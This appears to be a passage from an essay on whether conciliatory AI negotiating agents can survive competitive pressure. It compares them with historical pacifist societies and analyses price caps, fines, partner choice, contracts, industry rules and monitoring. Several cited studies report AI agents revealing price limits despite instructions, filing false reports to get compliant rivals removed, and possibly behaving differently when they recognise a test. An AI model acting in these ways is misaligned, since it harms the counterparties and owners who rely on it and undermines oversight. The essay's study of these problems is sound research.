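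The people of Parihaka failed to stop the government from taking the land, but they avoided the mass killing and enslavement that the Moriori suffered. One possible reason is that the government worried about how its actions would look, since it banned reporters from the scene and delayed publishing official documents for several years. But most colonists approved of the invasion, so local opinion can't have restrained the government much.

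Armed resistance hadn't saved the region's land either. NZHistory's *1600 armed police and volunteers attack pacifist settlement at Parihaka* notes that Tītokowaru, a Māori leader who had fought the government in the late 1860s, later joined the protest at Parihaka.

The villagers' approach resembled the nonpunitive strategy in Deutsch's experiments, which protected a player's interests without striking back. The Moriori's offer to share their land with people who were taking it was closer to turning the other cheek.

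### A pacifist government in Pennsylvania

Quakers, members of a Christian movement that rejects war, dominated Pennsylvania's elected assembly for over 70 years. William Penn founded the colony in 1681 and bought land from the Lenape (Delaware) people who lived there. For decades the colony had no militia, and settlers and the Lenape largely lived in peace.

The Quakers' pacifism had limits. The colony belonged to an empire with an army and a navy, and the assembly sometimes voted money "for the king's use" during wars, knowing that it might pay for soldiers. Some people who acted for the colony also treated its neighbors unfairly. In 1737 agents for Penn's sons used a doubtful old deed that supposedly granted as much land as a man could walk across in a day and a half, and hired fast runners to take a large area from the Lenape.

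In 1755, after the French and their allies defeated a British army nearby, Delaware and Shawnee fighters began attacking Pennsylvania's frontier settlements. Most settlers there weren't Quakers, and they demanded that the assembly protect them. The assembly's Quaker majority mostly lived in safer areas. In April 1756 the governor declared war on the Delaware and offered bounties for scalps. Six Quakers resigned from the assembly in June, others didn't run again, and the Quakers lost their majority.

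Pennsylvania therefore outlived its pacifist government. This is closer to what might happen to a conciliatory AI agent than the destruction of a whole people is, because a company that thinks its agent is too soft can replace it and carry on. However, the attacks don't show that peaceful relations were a mistake from the start, because the land fraud had given the Lenape good reason to be angry. Quakers later helped to arrange peace talks that led to a treaty in 1758.

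Pacifists without political power could fare much worse. In December 1763 a group of frontier settlers called the Paxton Boys killed six members of the Conestoga, a small Native American community living peacefully in Pennsylvania. Officials moved the other 14 into a building in Lancaster for safety, but the mob broke in and killed them all. In 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen killed 96 Delaware converts to the pacifist Moravian church at Gnadenhutten, in what is now Ohio. The militiamen blamed them for raids that others had carried out.

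### Surviving by moving

The Anabaptists, a Christian movement that began in Zurich in 1525, offer an unusual comparison because some of them fought and others were pacifists. In 1534 militant Anabaptists seized the German city of Münster. The city's bishop retook it with an army the following year and had the surviving leaders executed. European authorities also persecuted the pacifists severely, and executed perhaps 2,000 Anabaptists or more during the century. But the pacifists' descendants, including the Mennonites, Hutterites and Amish, still exist.

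Pacifist societies survived largely by moving to places where rulers would tolerate them. Catherine the Great wanted farmers to settle southern Russia, so she offered foreigners land and freedom from military service. Mennonites began arriving in 1789. When Russia introduced general conscription in the 1870s, about 18,000 Mennonites, roughly a third of those in Russia, left for North America, as did almost all of Russia's Hutterites.

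Most of the Mennonites who stayed accepted forestry work instead of military service. During the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, the state could no longer protect them, and armed bands killed hundreds. Some Mennonites formed self-defense units, but these didn't prevent the killings and may have provoked some of them.

Moving to the United States didn't end the danger for the Hutterites. The government drafted young Hutterite men during the First World War, and two of them died in 1918 after harsh treatment in military prisons. Most Hutterite colonies then moved to Canada.

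The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling roughly every 20 years. They have large families, and most of their children join the church. American police and soldiers protect them, though the Amish don't serve as either, much as retaliators protect doves in the hawk-dove game. Their growth shows that a pacifist way of life can spread quickly when others provide the defense, but not what would happen if everyone around them were pacifist too.

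### Evidence from many societies

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 deaths among 207 states that had existed since 1816, 50 of them through violence. Nearly all of these states had armed forces, so being willing to fight didn't guarantee survival. The most vulnerable were buffer states, which lie between two rivals, because each rival may want to conquer the buffer before the other does.

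Before 1945 a state disappeared about every three years. Violent state deaths have been rare since then, which Fazal attributes largely to an international norm against conquest that the United States has supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, Costa Rica got help from the Organization of American States and aircraft from the United States.

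Such examples suggest that a lightly defended state can survive if powerful outsiders oppose conquest. But Costa Rica was willing to use force when attacked, so it wasn't pacifist in the way the Moriori were. Fazal's data contain too few truly pacifist states to show how they compare with armed ones.

*The Human Potential for Peace* (2006), by the anthropologist Douglas Fry, lists over 70 societies that don't make war. In 2021 Fry and colleagues compared 16 "peace systems", meaning groups of neighboring societies that don't fight one another, with 30 other societies. The peace systems had stronger shared identities, closer ties and more customs that discouraged war. Examples of peace systems include the Nordic countries and several tribes of the upper Xingu River in Brazil.

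The study doesn't show whether these features cause peace or result from it. Members of a peace system may also still fight outsiders. The Iroquois nations of North America kept peace with one another but fought many of their neighbors. Peace systems may therefore owe much of their success to assortment, meaning that their members mostly deal with others who also keep the peace.

In the best-known study of nonviolent resistance, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns tended to attract more people and made it easier for soldiers and officials to change sides.

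Nonviolent revolutions have become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, while the success rate of violent ones had fallen to about 8%. Nonviolent campaigns had also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Governments may also have learned how to divide and suppress protest movements.

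Most of the campaigns behind these figures used strikes, boycotts and mass protests to make governing difficult. The figures are often quoted in support of pacifism, but they support refusing to kill more than refusing to resist. The advantage of nonviolence was also much smaller against foreign occupiers than against domestic governments. One likely reason is that a government usually needs its people's labor and taxes, whereas an invader may want only their land.

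### Gaps in the record

A count of known cases could be badly misleading if destroyed societies are less likely to leave records. Suppose there were once 100 pacifist and 100 armed societies, and that only some of the destroyed ones left any trace:

| | Pacifist | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Survived** | 40 | 60 |
| **Destroyed, with records** | 10 | 20 |
| **Destroyed, without records** | 50 | 20 |
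| **True survival rate** | 40% | 60% |
| **Survival rate among known societies** | 80% | 75% |

Historians who counted only the known societies would conclude that pacifists were slightly safer, even though they were much more likely to be destroyed.

The bias can also work the other way, because a massacre may attract more attention than a small community that quietly avoids its enemies. If 40 of 100 pacifist societies survived, but historians knew about only 15 of them and all 60 that were destroyed, they would put the survival rate at 20% instead of 40%.

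Much of what people know about the Moriori depends on a few survivors. Hirawanu Tapu, who was about 11 when the invaders arrived, later wrote out the 1862 petition and became a major source on Moriori language and traditions. If he and a handful of elders had died sooner, people might now know the Moriori mainly from their conquerors' accounts.

A peaceful society may also owe its survival to its location instead of its customs. Many peaceful societies live on islands, in mountains or in dense forests, where remoteness protects them from attack and reduces the need to fight. Some may even have become peaceful because fighting had failed. The Semai of the Malay Peninsula, whom anthropologists often cite as a peaceful people, long responded to slave raiders by fleeing into the forest.

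Chenoweth and Stephan's data could have a similar gap, because a protest that the authorities crush before it grows may never count as a campaign. This could make nonviolent resistance look more successful than it is, although small failed rebellions can go unrecorded too.

For these reasons, the cases can't establish what share of pacifist societies survive. They are more useful for comparing the conditions in which particular groups survived or failed.

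### Exit, protectors and outside norms

The main cases differed in what people refused to do, whether they could leave and who might protect them:

| Group | What they refused to do | Could they leave? | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moriori, 1835** | Kill, even in self-defense | No | None in practice for decades | Population fell by about 94% by 1862 |
| **Parihaka, 1879–81** | Use violence, though they obstructed surveys | Not without giving up the land | Little | Lost the land but rebuilt the village |
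| **Pennsylvania's Quakers, to 1756** | Fight or run a militia | Yes | British Empire | Gave up power but survived as a church |
| **Russia's Mennonites, from 1789** | Serve in the army | Yes, in the 1870s | The Russian state until 1917 | A third left, and many who stayed later suffered attacks |
| **Delaware converts, 1782** | Fight | Only with difficulty | None that worked | Militia killed 96 |

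The Moriori had no realistic way to leave. Their islands lacked trees large enough for ocean-going canoes, so they built rafts from flax stalks and kelp, which were very stable in rough water but suited only to trips of up to about 20 miles. The Mennonites could leave because they had ships, money from selling their farms and a country willing to accept them. Most AI purchasing agents can leave even more easily, since they can often switch suppliers within minutes, but an agent with only one possible supplier can't.

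A protector helps only if it has a reason to act. Catherine wanted the Mennonites' farming skills, but the British government gained little from protecting the Moriori. Protection can also end suddenly, as it did in Russia in 1917, or fail during an attack, as it did for the Conestoga in Lancaster. A group that relies on one protector should have another way to escape or defend itself.

The norms of outside powers influence what an aggressor can keep. The 1870 court let the invaders keep the Chatham Islands because they had conquered them before 1840, but in 1991 the coalition made Iraq give up Kuwait. If conquerors expect to lose whatever they take, they have less reason to attack even a neighbor that won't fight back.

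## What would let a conciliatory disposition last?

Pacifist societies mostly survived by moving away, finding a protector or living under powers that opposed conquest. Conciliatory AI agents might last for similar reasons. They might also last because their owners limit what they can give away, or because nobody notices what they lose. Dealing with the same agents repeatedly also helps, as the success of tit-for-tat shows, but many agents will meet only once or twice.

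### Limits on concession

The simplest protection is a walk-away point, a price beyond which the agent refuses to deal. The purchasing agent that splits the difference can pay $140 for a part that a firm agent buys for $110. If its owner forbids it to pay more than $125, a seller who knows its habit can open at $150 and get $125, but no more. The owner then pays at most $15 more per part than with the firm agent, instead of $30 more.

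A cap on repeated concessions limits the total loss. Suppose the agent can pay any one supplier a total of at most $45 above the usual price of $110 per sale, and after that it pays $110 or leaves. A supplier that always presses for $125 uses up this allowance in three sales. Over 20 sales the owner loses $45, compared with $300 under the price limit alone and $600 with neither limit.

These limits can also prevent good deals. A supplier whose costs really are $120 can sell at $125 three times. After that the agent turns it away, even though each further sale would have saved the owner $15.

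Language models don't reliably keep to such limits on their own. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the most capable. The study recommends an automatic profit check for weak models, but some newer models may need one too. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of ten recent models bargained over a price. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations where it knew nothing about the other side's limit.

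An agent can also treat its walk-away point as a target. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that AI buyers with generous budgets tended to accept a seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. An agent with a $125 limit might likewise see $125 as a good price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers using three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to.

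How much a revealed limit hurts depends on the model. Erdogan and colleagues compared negotiations where both sides knew each other's exact limits with ones where they knew only that a profitable deal existed. In negotiations of up to six messages, knowing the exact limits raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made the deals much less even. Grok sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain fairly evenly under the same conditions.

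The cap has a different weakness because a supplier can come back under a new name. In the example, each new name is worth up to another $45 to a supplier, so the cap works only if a new name costs more than that. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the same problem for reputation. A good reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more to steal before it starts again under another identity. Deposits that an agent forfeits for misconduct can discourage this, though they also make honest business more expensive. They wouldn't protect the cap, because a supplier that bargains hard hasn't broken any rule.

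### Fines for aggression

A fine can make aggression less profitable even when the victim doesn't resist. In the hawk-dove example, with a prize V of 4 and an injury cost C of 10, hawks make up 40% of a stable population. Suppose a hawk pays a fine f every time it attacks, whether the other side fights or retreats. Its advantage over a dove falls from (V − pC)/2 to (V − pC)/2 − f, where p is the share of hawks. The new advantage is zero when p = (V − 2f)/C. A fine of 1 halves the share of hawks to 20%, and a fine of 2 eliminates them.

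The fine must also cover attacks on doves. If the enforcer notices only fights between two hawks, the stable share of hawks is V/(C + 2f). A fine of 2 then leaves 29% hawks, and no fine removes them completely. Enforcers could easily miss attacks on conciliatory AI agents, because an agent that gives in leaves no failed deal or lawsuit to investigate.

Fining doves by mistake weakens the effect of fining hawks, because the share of hawks depends on the difference between their fines. If hawks are fined 2 per contest and doves are mistakenly fined 1, the result is the same as fining only the hawks 1.

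It is unclear who should impose fines on AI agents. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several possibilities in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, told to care only about their own gains, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Programs that always cheated joined in stages, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The honest agents' average total points were:

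| Arrangement | Points |
|---|---|
| **A neutral mediator can carry out trades for both sides** | 1,556 |
| **Agents can drop and add trading partners** | 1,352 |
| **A central regulator fines and suspends cheats** | 1,288 |
| **Agents can only send messages** | 1,209 |
| **Agents can sign binding contracts** | 1,130 |
| **Everyone sees reputation scores** | 1,105 |
| **Victims can pay to file complaints** | 852 |
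| **Agents can pay to punish one another** | 685 |

The regulator's fines raised the total by only about 7% over messages alone, while letting agents punish one another reduced it by 43%. Ng and Shen attribute the drop to free-riding, in which each agent leaves the punishing to others. But free-riding alone should have left the total near 1,209, so the punishment that did take place probably lowered it. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

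Aggressive agents can also turn enforcement against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report rule-breakers in three simulated settings and removed any agent that was reported. Half the agents were models trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In the two settings where agents competed for users, these models filed many false reports, and compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In the hawk-dove formula, this amounts to fining doves nearly as much as hawks.

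A better system tracked each agent's reliability over time and increasingly penalized repeated false reports. It wrongly removed half as many compliant agents while catching the same share of bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test whether conciliatory agents would report aggressors at all. An agent that avoids conflict might not, and would then depend on others to report them.

Another difficulty is that some agents keep no memory between tasks, so punishment can't teach them anything. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, therefore uses sanctions partly to contain agents, for example by slowing them down, and holds their operators responsible. Selection can still work without memory, because a fine costs the agent's owner money and so gives the owner a reason to switch to another agent.

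*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading enforcement among the parties an agent deals with. Once someone had verified a breach, each party would restrict its dealings with the offender in proportion to the breach, then lift the restrictions after the offender made amends. The consequences would fall on a registered legal person. The scheme would not rely on one powerful enforcer, but somebody would still have to verify breaches.

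### Meeting and choosing similar partners

Doves do well with each other, so anything that brings them together helps them. Suppose each agent is matched with its own kind with probability r, and otherwise with an agent chosen at random. If a single hawk appears among doves, its descendants or copies earn −3 when they meet each other and 4 when they meet a dove, for an average of 4 − 7r. Doves earn 2, so hawks can't invade once r reaches 2/7, or about 29%. In general, this threshold is V/(V + C).

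Below the threshold, the stable share of hawks is V/C − r/(1 − r). Adding a fine on every attack changes it to V/C − (r + 2f/C)/(1 − r), so moderate versions of both can achieve what neither does alone:

| Extra chance of meeting one's own kind | Hawks with no fine | With a fine of 0.5 | With a fine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| **10%** | 29% | 18% | 7% |
| **20%** | 15% | 2.5% | 0% |
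| **29%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choice of partners can also increase the share of hawks, because hawks prefer to meet doves. If hawks seek out doves so successfully that r becomes −10%, the share of hawks rises to 49%. Doves therefore need to be able to refuse a partner as well as look for a better one.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* analyzes a large population in which any two agents will leave their current partners if both would do better together. In one example, the best joint result is worth 10 points but gives one partner 8 and the other 2. Two selfish agents can't sustain this result and get 3 each. Agents that care only about the joint total do sustain it, but they are equally content with 2 points or 8, so a selfish enough partner can always take the 8.

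The paper identifies two dispositions that do at least as well as any competitor. Agents with the first insist on the best joint result, then want as much of it as they can get. If such an agent is stuck with 2, it leaves and finds another of its kind, and the two take turns in the better role, averaging 5 each. Agents with the second disposition value only dealings with their own kind, and in those dealings they maximize the joint total.

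When agents can't see each other's dispositions, only the second kind of agent always keeps its advantage. The first kind might stay in a bad match because a new partner could be worse, but the second loses nothing by leaving because it places no value on dealing with outsiders.

These results favor agents that are generous within a partnership but ready to end it, which is a form of conditional conciliation. The second disposition, ignoring outsiders, would make a business miss profitable deals with them. If one developer's agents dealt only with each other, they could also shut out honest competitors. The model also assumes that finding a new partner is easy, so it doesn't apply to a buyer with only one possible supplier.

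The market simulation provides some evidence that partner choice helps honest agents. Honest agents that could both see reputation scores and cut ties with cheats earned 12% more than those that could only send messages. Being able to see the scores but not cut ties didn't help.

### Enforceable agreements

A binding contract can protect a conciliatory agent from broken promises. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 3 points. A player whose opponent cooperates now earns 2 points by defecting, down from 5, but 3 by cooperating. A player whose opponent defects now earns 3 points by cooperating, up from 0, but only 1 by defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

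Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested contracts and other arrangements with six versions of language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They then simulated selection with the replicator equation. On a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates, average payoffs were:

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
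| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners, with a record of each one's past moves** | 32% | Not tested |
| **A mediator that can act for the players** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts with payments between players** | 80% | 100% |

Selection thus removed cooperation when agents had no way to protect it and strengthened it when they did. This is some of the most direct evidence that the same competitive pressure can have opposite effects on cooperation.

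But it didn't save every cooperative model. GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated without protection, died out there and did badly with contracts and mediators. It sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable, even when it understood that another choice was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts and averaged only 56% in the equal mix. It could earn 80% after selection reduced the number of defectors, but that was still less than the leading models earned. Enforcement seems to have favored models that used it well over models that were simply conciliatory.

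Agents can also write their own contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of colored squares. Each player started with chips of mostly one color and might need the other to supply chips for some of its moves. Without contracts, players broke an average of 32% of their promises to supply chips, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. With contracts enforced by a program, pairs earned 89% of the possible total, up from 77%.

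On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Contracts to pay for specific moves raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is encouraging for weaker agents, but it also means stronger ones had little reason to sign. They may demand more once they learn to use their advantage.

Contracts don't protect an agent from agreeing to bad terms. When players could instead promise each other points for finishing, only one side received anything in 39% of the contracts on unequal boards. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. A soft agent could sign such a contract and be unable to get out of it, so it still needs a walk-away point.

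How a contract is written also matters. On boards where both players needed help, both finished 61% of the time without contracts, 79% with contracts in computer code and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts seem to have led models to think they didn't need to trade further, even when the contract didn't cover everything they needed.

Contracts can also do more harm than good. In Ng and Shen's market, agents that could sign them completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They breached 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice as much as a traded good. The mediator worked better because it was free, took one step to use, and prevented cheating when both sides used it. The most effective of six attempts to disrupt it with lies and fake offers reduced honest agents' points by only 13%. Real mediators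 would need the power to deliver goods or hold payments, and many would charge for it.

### Rules for every developer

A rule that binds all developers could stop them from making agents tougher to keep up with one another. In the earlier example of two firms choosing how much to sell, each owner paid a bonus that made its manager more aggressive, and both firms earned $11.52 instead of $16. The same could happen with instructions to AI agents. If a rule banned the bonus, each firm would earn $16 again. A firm that broke the rule could earn $18, so the expected penalty would have to exceed $2. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $8.

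Banning the bonus would hurt the firms' customers, however. It raises the price from $2.40 to $4 and reduces sales from 9.6 units to 8, so customers lose about $14 while the firms together gain about $9. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less on price, and calling the agreement a safety standard wouldn't necessarily make it legal.

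A standard is easier to defend if it targets conduct that destroys value or deceives people, such as cyberattacks, threats and invented price quotes. It could still let developers build agents that haggle hard. Even under such a standard, developers that shared detailed data on how their agents bargain might use it to coordinate prices, so an independent inspector or a government agency could collect the data instead.

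Rules against collusion could also catch some conciliatory agents by accident. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes penalizing AI agents for collusion during training, or restricting whom they can deal with. A pricing agent that avoids price wars without colluding might look much like one that is colluding.

Inspectors would need to test the agent that a company actually uses, including its instructions, and keep checking after updates. They would also have to look at offers and results, since an agent can bargain aggressively while sending pleasant messages. An inspector may be able to learn of the bonus in the example, because it works only if the rival knows about it. Lying to a supplier is harder to find because it works best when nobody knows.

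The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties that such tests could measure, including how easily others can exploit an agent and whether it helps enforce norms against third parties. It warns that current models react strongly to how a situation is described and may behave differently when they recognize a test. It also predicts that strong commercial incentives will limit what regulators can do about some properties.

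If a rule misses even a few developers, they gain a large advantage, like that of the first hawk among doves. Developers in countries that reject the rule could supply tough agents, and so could anyone able to modify a freely available model. Platforms could refuse to admit agents that haven't passed inspection, but hard bargainers might then move to platforms that don't require inspection.

### Losses that nobody notices

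A conciliatory agent can also last because its owner doesn't realize it is getting worse deals. The buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* came in under budget, which may look like success to someone who doesn't know that a better negotiator would have paid less. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair as people with the stronger model did.

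The more prices vary for other reasons, the harder it is for an owner to detect a loss. Suppose a soft agent overpays by $2.50 per purchase. If it buys all sorts of goods, with a standard deviation in price of $15, a standard statistical test would need about 565 purchases from it and as many from an agent that doesn't overpay to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it keeps buying the same part, with a standard deviation of only $2, about ten purchases from each would be enough. Soft agents should therefore last longer in household shopping than in industrial purchasing.

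Selection can be much slower when many customers don't know which agents do better. If only one customer in ten notices and responds, a 10% advantage for tough agents falls to roughly 1%, and they take about ten times as long to spread.

Soft agents can stay in use because their owners don't notice what they lose, but this serves the owners poorly, since they continue to bear the losses. Needlessly harsh agents last just as well when their owners don't notice the deals they lose. Soft agents are also exposed to counterparts that keep better records than the owners do. A company that bargains with thousands of copies of the same agent can learn its habits long before any one customer has made enough purchases to notice a problem.

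Cheap monitoring could suddenly end the protection that lets a conciliatory disposition last. An automatic profit check blocks a conciliatory agent's worst deals, but it also gives the owner a record of how often the agent tried to make them.
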